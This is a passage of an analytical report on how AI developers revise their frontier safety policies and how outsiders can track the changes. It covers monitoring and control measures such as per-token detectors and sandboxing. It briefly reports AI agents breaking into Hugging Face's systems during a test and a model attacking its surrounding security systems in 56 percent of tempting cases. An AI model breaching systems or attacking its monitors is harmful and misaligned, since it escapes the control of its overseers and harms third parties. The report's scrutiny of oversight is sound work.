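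A developer may also have to rely on a different kind of evidence as its models improve. Under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic was to measure automation of an entry-level researcher's work "by performance on representative tasks". By the time of its February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6, it was relying on more subjective assessments, as it had acknowledged in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The policy did not change between May 2025 and late February 2026, so comparing versions during those months would not have revealed this shift.

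In this case, Anthropic responded by doing more than its policory required. If a model crossed the threshold, the policy called for a written case identifying the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February. But the commitment was not in the policy, so comparing policy versions would not have shown whether Anthropic had later dropped it either.

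The scope of testing can also depend on how a developer interprets the word "frontier". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on 14 April 2025, the day before it published version 2 of its framework. The company said that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. But according to AllSides (2025), a spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model".

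Version 2 covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release and gives o1 and o3 as examples, but it does not define "frontier". The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI also promises to publish test results only for "major deployments", which it does not define either. OpenAI may have run the tests on GPT-4.1, but the missing report shows that it can leave outsiders without any results by deciding that a model does not count as frontier.

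OpenAI interpreted its framework more cautiously in 2026. Under version 2 of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. On 7 August, OpenAI instead announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and tightened its security while it kept testing. Having to rule out a dangerous capability is a stricter standard than having to confirm one, because uncertain results count against the model. OpenAI did not say whether it would apply the same standard to later models.

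OpenAI paraphrased the Critical threshold when it confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it. To reach Critical under the framework, a model must develop working exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems, with no human involved. The paraphrase omits the severity levels, and its phrase "without a person guiding each step" could include a model that needs occasional human help. OpenAI may only have wanted to use plain language, but if its evaluators used the looser wording, they applied a lower threshold than the published one.

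Between these two announcements, OpenAI introduced new requirements for training and testing in its blog post of 18 August. For models of "Sol capability or higher", automated systems must now monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which the model uses tools. "Sol" refers to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. Monitoring had previously concentrated on the work OpenAI considered riskiest. The company also wrote that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended, but did not specify how strong it must be.

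These requirements are stricter than before, and OpenAI announced them openly. It said it would bring the new safeguards together in its framework later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is also separate from the framework and covers alignment testing and monitoring for models used inside the company. To find OpenAI's current testing rules, a reader would therefore have to read the April 2025 framework and several later posts, and work out which of them still applied.

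### Why comparing versions misses these changes

Frameworks generally leave out the details of individual tests. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI left them to a scorecard that it planned to update frequently, and the sample entries had placeholders such as "X%" instead of scores. In version 2, OpenAI does not publish the scores that serve as indicative thresholds for its automated tests and refers readers to system cards for more about the tests. It also reserves the right to use "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

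When test thresholds are set outside the framework, a developer can improve a test without rewriting the whole policy, which is useful when models quickly outgrow old benchmarks. The developer can also change the effective threshold without editing the framework. For example, if OpenAI raised the indicative threshold on a biology test from 60 to 80 percent between two releases, a model that scored 70 percent would have been a possible High model before the change. Afterwards, the Safety Advisory Group could conclude from the same score that the model was below High and recommend no further action, even though the text of the framework had not changed.

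Zhu excludes system cards from the study because they report how a developer applied its framework at one point in time. That limit is sensible for a study of standing commitments, but it means the nineteen revisions Zhu dated would not include the change in this example. An outsider could find the change by comparing the two models' system cards if OpenAI had published the pass mark in both, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

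## Changes to the safeguards and consequences

A capability threshold matters only if the developer has to do something when a model reaches it. The developer may have to protect the model better, hold back its release or stop training. Companies have revised all of these obligations since 2023, and one company made its revision eight days before releasing a model under the revised rule.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

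Anthropic used to sort its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with one standard for security and another for deployment. In early 2025 all its models were at ASL-2, with security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. If a model reached the CBRN-3 weapons threshold, or if Anthropic could not rule out that it had, the company had to apply the ASL-3 standards.

The ASL-3 security standard concerned theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The policy explicitly excluded employees who were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

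Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from 14 May 2025, widened that exclusion. An amended footnote put all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" outside the standard. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or was allowed to request temporary access. On 22 May Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standards.

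The definition of "sophisticated" depends entirely on access, not skill. An employee with no hacking skill counts as sophisticated if they are allowed to request temporary access to the right machine. The standard still covers theft by employees who cannot request that access. "Internal employees" stayed on the list of attackers that Anthropic must defend against, so anyone who skipped the footnote would have seen the same list as before.

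Anthropic described the change as minor and gave its reasons in the changelog. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and the company thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's refusals on almost any subject) than through theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees would be able to steal them. The standard also applied at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic argued that the main danger there was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

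Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected publicly the day after the launch. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. He reasoned that if the phrase covers every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, a large share of the technical staff could be outside the standard. He also doubted that the company could still be highly protected against organized criminals, since they commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

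Greenblatt also disputed the reasons in the changelog, arguing that people may steal a valuable model for purposes unrelated to weapons and that the copy could then spread widely. This seems a strong reply to Anthropic's argument about CBRN-3, because a single leaked copy would give many people a model without safeguards. On AI R&D-4, he argued that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, which under version 2.2 could include models far more capable than Opus 4.

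Greenblatt's other concern was whether Anthropic had been complying with its own policy before the revision. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If the security Anthropic had ready met only the new standard, the company may have been in breach until 14 May. Greenblatt listed ways it could still have complied. It might have used temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or made its decision about Opus 4 only after the policy had changed. Outsiders could not tell which of these had happened.

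Anthropic stressed at the launch that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. This does not settle whether the company complied with its policy, which required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever it could not show otherwise.

The change was not a silent revision, although Greenblatt called it quiet. The changelog gave the old exclusion, the new one and the reasons for the change, and Greenblatt himself praised Anthropic for publishing a marked-up comparison. The changelog showed that the standard had become weaker, but only the footnote explained that "sophisticated" included anyone who could request access.

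### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", and each later level by the time it reached the one before. On the day Opus 4 launched, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4.

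Anthropic replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was partly true. Version 2.2 had two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, that Anthropic expected would require ASL-4 safeguards. But in October 2024 the company had stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term only for sets of safeguards. Under that definition, ASL-4 was still largely undefined, because Anthropic had put off describing the safeguards to "a future update".

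Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had originally promised to have both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds, before it trained an ASL-3 model. Version 2.2 had no such tests for ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson, asked about the promise, called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The version history on the company's website did not explicitly mention the promise's removal, although a redline linked from the same page discussed it. Obsolete added the detail about the redline after publication.

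Anthropic had announced the removal elsewhere, in the March 2025 changelog for version 2.1, so this was not a silent revision either. It wrote, "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations". It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

It is less clear when the promise ended. The changelog entry for October 2024 describes about a dozen changes but does not mention this one. If the promise lapsed with that revision, as the spokesperson's answer suggests, Anthropic took more than five months to record the change.

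The spokesperson also rejected the idea that the company could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, must propose any change. The board must then approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic set up to help hold the company to account. This process may stop a careless change, but it does not show outsiders which commitments the company has removed.

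Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer defines future AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company now uses ASLs only to describe the safeguards it already has, because it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected CBRN-4, the higher weapons threshold, to require ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect the model's weights against governments. In version 3.0, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share policy recommendations with governments. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research institute RAND, now appears only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

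### Anthropic's promise to pause

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many frameworks share, including a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the developer has suitable safeguards. Anthropic has had three versions of this commitment.

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. It could loosen this commitment in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

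Version 2.0, from October 2024, turned the general promise into a series of steps that were still in place in version 2.2. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. These could include blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network.

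If interim measures were not enough to protect a model against misuse, Anthropic would withdraw it and offer one below the threshold instead. Anthropic promised that "we will delete model weights" if the measures were not enough to protect the model against theft. The company also monitored the capabilities of models in training. If one became as capable as the model that lacked adequate security, training would pause until ASL-3 security was in place. Training could then resume even if the safeguards against misuse were not ready.

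These steps were more precise than the 2023 promise, though they also gave Anthropic more ways to avoid a pause. The company expected to rarely need the stronger measures. Still, deleting the weights would destroy the product of an expensive training run, and an outsider could easily understand what the company had promised.

Version 3.0 has no promise to delete weights and no general promise to pause. The company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry, reasoning that a careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay development and deployment, but only in two situations:

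| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors in reducing risk |

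Suppose Anthropic and one competitor both have highly capable models, and neither can make a strong argument for safety. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not ahead and its competitor lacks a strong safety argument. Anthropic would still have to make a significant effort to adopt any clearly better safeguard the competitor used, if it could do so at similar cost, but it would not necessarily delay anything. Under version 2.2, the competitor's actions would have mattered only if Anthropic had invoked a special exception.

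Version 3.0 also defines "highly capable" narrowly. For now, Anthropic applies the term only to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is also its threshold for AI research. A model that could help produce novel biological weapons would not trigger a promise to delay unless it also met that definition. As long as the two definitions stay linked, raising the research threshold also postpones when these promises take effect.

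Version 3.0 added some obligations. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a model largely because other developers' systems pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions and told the board and the trust about them. Anthropic must also publicly acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These changes improve oversight, but they require Anthropic to justify going ahead, whereas the old steps could require it to stop.

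Anthropic announced that it was ending the unilateral promise, both in the introduction to version 3.0 and in its post about the revision. The two-sentence changelog entry calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the post. Neither the entry nor the introduction mentions the deletion of weights.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Anthropic could already relax its safeguards in response to competitors before version 3.0. In a footnote to version 2.2, the company wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it lowered them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into making the case for regulation to the US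 government.

OpenAI added a similar clause in version 2 of its framework. Fortune reported that the company may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics immediately objected to the clause, which could make one developer's carelessness a reason for another to relax its requirements.

Under OpenAI's conditions, it would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had changed. It would also have to judge that its adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

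As written, OpenAI's clause is stricter than the one in Anthropic's footnote, which let Anthropic act on a forecast that a competitor would soon pass a threshold and did not require Anthropic to stay safer than that competitor. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met its conditions, and two developers that each considered themselves more careful than the other could both lower their safeguards in response to each other.

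OpenAI announced the clause, so adding it was not a silent revision. But the clause lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards without publishing a new version of the framework. Comparing versions would not reveal such a change, so OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment is important.

### Rules for release at OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI also replaced its main release rule, which required a model to score Medium or lower after safeguards. Version 2 instead requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it releases a model at the High threshold. The new rule sets no target level, so release depends mostly on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

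*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High models "super vague". It described the safeguards against misuse as pointing in a reasonable direction, but found it unclear how much assurance would be enough and impossible to judge the level of security from the principles listed. The old rule also depended on judgment, since OpenAI had to decide what score a model deserved once its safeguards were in place. Version 2 improved on the old rule in one respect, by requiring OpenAI to document its safeguards and test their effectiveness in a Safeguards Report.

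Meta changed its policy for models at its High threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and it announced the change. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier framework also called on Meta to reduce the risk of such a model to a moderate level, after which the company could release it. But the default is now release, whereas before, a team could not release a High model until it had brought the risk down to a stated level. The phrase "Deploy with mitigations" alone does not indicate how much the mitigations have to achieve.

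Google DeepMind used to write that it "will" update a model's safety case after release, but later changed the verb to "may". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company has reduced a model's risks to an acceptable level. On Zhu's scale of obligation, the commitment fell from the top tier to the third. Users might find a new jailbreak a month after release that undermines the argument on which DeepMind approved the model. DeepMind could now leave the safety case as it was without breaking its commitment, which it could not do under the old wording.

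xAI dropped its promise of external testing for safeguards in August 2025. Outside tests are especially useful here because a safeguard has to withstand people who are trying to defeat it, and the staff who designed it may share the same blind spots. xAI did not announce the change.

Developers have also announced some reductions so plainly that the changes attracted little attention. In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed that it no longer promised ASL-2 protection against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The changelog also notes that version 1.0 automatically required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication, meaning it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Version 2.0 made this ability a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations.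 The company explained that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered would require ASL-3.

### OpenAI at the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework in August 2026. Version 2 requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches Critical, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified a Critical standard, which the framework does not describe.

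On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

OpenAI was also dealing with a recent security breach. During a cybersecurity test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

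In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework; the press described this as a rewrite. The company wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document. In the meantime, it set out new safeguards for its research:

- Code written by a model must run in stronger isolation, so that no single break-in gives access to the internet or to other internal networks.
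- Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.
- OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity. If a likely violation is serious and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

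OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. In practice, the measures seem considerably stricter than anything in the April 2025 framework, but the wording is weaker than the measures themselves. "Aim to" and "expected to" are both in the second tier of obligation, and OpenAI qualified its description of how staff respond with "in our current implementation".

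OpenAI had been holding back the large training run for future versions of Astra, but restarted it on 28 August, four days before confirming that Astra was at Critical. Smaller runs had continued throughout August under tighter controls.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development therefore depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. The company can argue that it had specified one by the time it restarted the run, because it had put new safety and security requirements in place. But the framework does not state where OpenAI must specify the standard or who has to see it, and the company published its requirements in posts without labeling any of them as the Critical standard. As a result, outsiders cannot check whether a halt was required or when it could end.

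The post of 1 September comes closest to describing what OpenAI requires at that level. Safeguards must stop malicious users from developing attacks with the model, and must detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did.

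These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra was better protected than its predecessor, but they do not show how good the protection had to be, because OpenAI published no required score for either test. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is essentially the standard that version 2 already applies to models at High. The company planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, starting with a small group of testers. By late October it had released a model called GPT-6 Astra without revising the framework.

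OpenAI has published several documents that a reader could mistake for the new framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document from May 2026, predates the August statement. On 28 September, OpenAI offered "initial guidelines" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its items from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's 18 November post was not a new version either.

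The September guidelines are the best indication of what the new framework might contain. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". Under such a rule, OpenAI would have to justify continuing a training run in writing even if the model were below Critical. As of early December 2026, it had not adopted one, and the April 2025 framework still applied to Astra.

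## How revisions are announced and how outsiders find the rest

Most readers learn about a revision from whatever the developer publishes alongside it. Zhu sorted these accounts of the nineteen revisions since 2023 into four forms, which differ in how much a reader can learn without comparing the old and new texts.

| Form of account | Revisions | New versions it came with | What a reader can learn from it |
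|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | 5 | Anthropic 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 | Every change of wording, but not which changes matter |
| Itemised changelog | 6 | Anthropic 2.0 and 2.1, OpenAI 2, Google DeepMind 3.1, Meta 2, Microsoft's second version | The changes the developer chose to list |
| Narrative post | 4 | Anthropic 3.0, Google DeepMind 2.0 and 3.0, Naver 2.0 | The main themes and the reasons for them |
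| None | 4 | All of xAI's | Nothing |

Only Anthropic publishes redlines. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest rewrite. A redline shows every edit but doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones. The redline for version 3.1 has fifteen marked passages. Zhu found that six were editorial, such as the new date, and that the other nine made up five material changes. For two of the five, readers could not tell from anything Anthropic published whether the company was now bound more or less than before.

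On its website, Anthropic explained two of the updates in that revision and described the rest as "smaller edits for style and clarity". The rest included a change to the rule on internal models and Risk Reports, which a reader without the redline would have assumed was stylistic.

An itemised changelog is quicker to read, and it works well when each item is specific. In its website entry for version 3.2, Anthropic reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could now request outside review of Risk Reports and had to approve the choice of reviewers. Readers can see from this entry what changed and in which direction, but they can't tell from any changelog whether the developer left something out.

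Narrative posts explain the reasons for a revision better than lists of changes do. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is about 14,000 words long, compared with 291 for Microsoft's account of its 2026 revision. Anthropic's account explains why the company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, but a reader could not use it to compile a list of the commitments that changed. Microsoft's lists six items with very little explanation.

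xAI's readers first have to notice that the document has changed. In February 2025 the company revised its first draft after ten days, and Zhu found only one material change. The revision of June 2026 had 44. Readers had no indication that the second needed much more attention than the first.

### How a change escapes notice

The simplest way to revise a policy silently is to leave the change out of the announcement, as with OpenAI's footnote on fine-tuned models. A reader can find such a change only by comparing the complete texts of the old and new versions.

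A vague entry at least shows readers where to look. Anyone puzzled by Microsoft's line about its "update cadence" can compare the commitment in both versions. The check takes a minute, but few people will make it if the entry sounds routine.

In a same-label re-upload, the developer replaces the file without changing the version number, so readers waiting for a new version never see one. Meta (2025) originally wrote that version 1.1 of its framework covered upcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. In the replacement file, which Zhu dates to 28 March 2025, Meta deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only equal the best available. This edit affects every promise in the document, because the framework's rules on testing and release apply only to models within its scope.

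The replacement file contains a second material change. Meta had promised not to release a model that gave significant help toward "a catastrophic outcome". The new text refers instead to "a threat scenario", Meta's term for an essential part of the path to such an outcome. This may have been a correction, since the table of thresholds in the original file already used the new phrase. If anything, the change made the promise stricter, because it is easier to show that a model helps with one part of the path than with all of it.

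Outsiders can detect re-uploads by comparing file hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. Two files with the same label but different hashes therefore have different contents. Of the nine re-uploads in Zhu's collection, only Meta's contained a material change. xAI replaced its August 2025 framework after two days to delete "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organizations that it said had helped identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu judged that edit not material, though some readers would want to know why the name was removed.

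Relocated commitments are harder to detect. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security program. It expected these to include independent checks of its threat modeling, sample audits of whether its controls worked, and regular tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 has no such passage, so Zhu first recorded the commitment as removed. Zhu reclassified it as relocated after an AI coder, in three further runs, matched it each time to a passage in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. That passage is much less specific, stating that the company's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's account of version 3.0 does not connect the two documents, so a reader would have to search the framework to find the passage.

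Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025 to meet a requirement of California's new law. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, considers it a poor substitute for the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If that is right, an outsider who finds a missing commitment in a companion document still has to check whether it is as binding as before.

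In the March 2026 changelog entry for its compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers "across all four systemic risk categories", but didn't say whether they had become stricter. Outsiders can't check the entry because Anthropic later withdrew the framework's earlier versions. They can partly reconstruct the later revisions because Anthropic tied those to updates of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for which the redlines are public. Anthropic mentioned no such update in the March entry.

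Because the first version of the compliance framework has been withdrawn, outsiders also can't confirm that the audit commitment was moved there when Anthropic dropped it from its main policy on 24 February 2026. The framework was still in its first version then, but Zhu's matching passage comes from the July version. Only a copy saved at the time would settle the question, and Zhu describes the portal as gated, which usually keeps out automatic archiving software.

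### From a saved file to a list of changes

Finding these changes without the developer's help takes six steps: saving the file, hashing it, extracting the text, comparing versions, matching commitments, and checking the result against the developer's account. Microsoft's February 2026 revision is a good example because both versions are short and the company published a change log.

Finding unannounced revisions starts with saving the document on a regular schedule, along with its address and the date. Zhu's collection has three files for Microsoft. The original, from 8 February 2025, survives in the Internet Archive. Microsoft replaced it on 26 February 2025 and published the second version a year later. Version numbers don't reliably show how many files there should be. Meta called its first public framework version 1.1 but described it in the text as the first iteration, and Zhu never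 assumed from a gap in the numbering that another version existed.

Outsiders can next compare file hashes. For Microsoft's three files, these begin 56f902f, da0d8b and 3282e4f. The first two files are both labeled version 1, so their different hashes immediately show that Microsoft re-uploaded the document with changes. The hashes don't show what changed, which could be anything from a comma to a threshold.

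To find out what changed, software has to extract plain text from the PDF files, which can introduce errors. In the first upload of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), "low or medium" comes out as "lor medium" and "threshold" as "thresh". The re-upload fixed these faults. Extraction can also lose information. Google DeepMind once replaced a file to correct a link, and Zhu could not see the new destination in the extracted text, so it is worth keeping the original files as well.

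A program can then mark every sentence that differs between the two versions. Many of these differences are harmless. Microsoft renamed its "tracked capabilities" as "tracked high-risk capabilities", which changed sentences throughout the document. Microsoft also removed the duplicate of a passage about security infrastructure that it had printed twice in 2025, which can look as if the passage itself was deleted.

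The slowest step is matching each commitment in the old version to its counterpart in the new one, which may be in a different section and worded differently. Reviewers also have to look for new commitments that have no predecessor. Zhu traced 40 commitments from Microsoft's first version and found 21 material changes, including eight additions. Across all the revisions in the study, a Claude model did the initial matching for 710 commitments. Zhu then checked every passage the model had quoted against the files, which would reveal invented quotations but not incorrect matches.

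Finally, the reader compares the changes with the developer's account of them. The table does this for six of the differences between the 2025 text and Microsoft's 2026 version.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Entry in the change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tracked | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation | States both additions |
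| Discussion of how to improve the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
| Repeat of the in-depth capability assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the deployed model's risk profile | "Adjusting the cadence", to match emerging industry standards |
| Models that must undergo initial screening | Those built for or expected to have frontier capabilities, and any pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that laws on frontier models cover, and substantially fine-tuned models | Aligns the scope with regulations and adds a definition of substantial fine-tuning |
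| Review of the list of tracked capabilities | "Frequently" | No stated frequency | None |
| Publication of revisions | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for all material revisions | None |

Microsoft clearly announced the two new capabilities. It only partly announced the next three changes, giving their subjects in the log but not the new rules. The last two have no entry of their own and could be covered only by the log's final line, "Other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". Zhu does not count generic lines like this as announcements, because they would fit any change.

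The change to the in-depth assessment matters more than the longer interval between discussions. Microsoft used to have to repeat the assessment every six months, even if it believed nothing had changed. It now repeats the assessment only after noticing a material change, so it could miss a danger it had not thought to look for. That risk is limited, though, because Microsoft still screens the models in scope every six months and assesses in depth any that show frontier capabilities.

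It is less clear whether the change of scope weakens the framework. The laws may cover models that Microsoft would not have considered frontier models, but Microsoft no longer has to screen a model just because its teams are building it for frontier capabilities. Under the new rule, the framework's scope also changes whenever legislators change which models a law covers, and comparing Microsoft's documents would not show this.

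The log omits some changes that Microsoft could have taken credit for. The 30-day limit on publishing revisions is a firmer promise than "where appropriate". Microsoft also strengthened its wording on outside testing, from involving external experts "as appropriate" to engaging qualified third parties in ways that suit the model's risk.

The matching requires judgment. In a sentence it later deleted, Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it also used other forms of monitoring as appropriate, "including for example" automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Zhu's rules treat "including" and "for example" in opposite ways, so two careful readers could disagree about whether Microsoft had dropped a commitment to monitor the chain of thought.

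### Who keeps the copies and compares them

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages, is the most important source of old versions. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from there, including both of Meta's files labeled version 1.1. The archive doesn't flag changes, so someone has to compare the copies to find them. Meta's original wording is also in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, although that copy is unofficial and leaves out figures and most footnotes. Having two independent copies is useful if a developer disputes what an old file contained.

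The Midas Project's Watchtower website logs changes to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones, and cases where the project believes a company has broken its policy. Gallagher's examples cover OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The site was still available in September 2026, when Zhu cited it. Zhu notes that Watchtower documents the problem without measuring how common it is. The site is useful for finding changes, but a policy with no logged changes may still have changed.

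Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services, has the most regular schedule. Since 11 November 2025, its collection on generative AI has saved 56 documents from 12 services twice a day, using a server in Bremen, Germany. As of November 2026, its data had been available without interruption for the previous 30 days. But the collection is meant for studying how companies regulate the use of their products, mostly through rules for customers, whereas a safety framework contains rules for the developer. It also started too late to capture any of the nine re-uploads that Zhu found.

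Researchers have also compared frameworks by hand. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria and listed the changes two of them made to their frameworks during the study. They found that some commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification. Zhu checked the collection against their work, and all nine passages they quote with page references matched the saved files. A study like this gives a careful reading of a few revisions, but developers keep revising their frameworks after it ends.

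Zhu's collection is the most complete for safety frameworks. It has 43 framework files, counting re-uploads, and nine entries for companion documents, three of which are the withdrawn Anthropic versions. Anyone can download the files, recompute the hashes and dispute how Zhu classified a change. Zhu has promised to publish corrections and keep earlier releases available. But the collection only covers versions up to September 2026 and doesn't send alerts, so it can't replace a service that checks for new files every day.

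### False alarms

ConductAtlas, a service with a free archive and paid analysis, sends alerts. Its *AI governance observatory* lists safety frameworks among the documents it tracks across 59 AI platforms. ConductAtlas's records show how automatic comparison can go wrong.

On 11 August 2026, ConductAtlas reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Its software had detected a changed hash and one modified sentence, which was a list of suggested articles at the foot of the web page. OpenAI had added a post about cyber defense, and an older one had dropped off. The captured text was only eight sentences long, so the service was evidently comparing versions of the page that introduces the framework, not the framework itself. A week later OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and anyone following both documents could easily have connected the two events.

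Meta's page produced far more alerts. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) recorded fifteen changes to Meta's Frontier AI Framework between 8 July and 19 August 2026, all of them caused by links to company news, including articles about WhatsApp usernames, smart glasses and a data center in Louisiana. The service rated every change as low in severity and noted in most of its summaries that the framework itself was unaffected. In a few, it treated the news links as part of the framework. For example, when a headline about a tool to alert parents replaced one about image generation, it described a shift in the framework's "featured examples or case studies".

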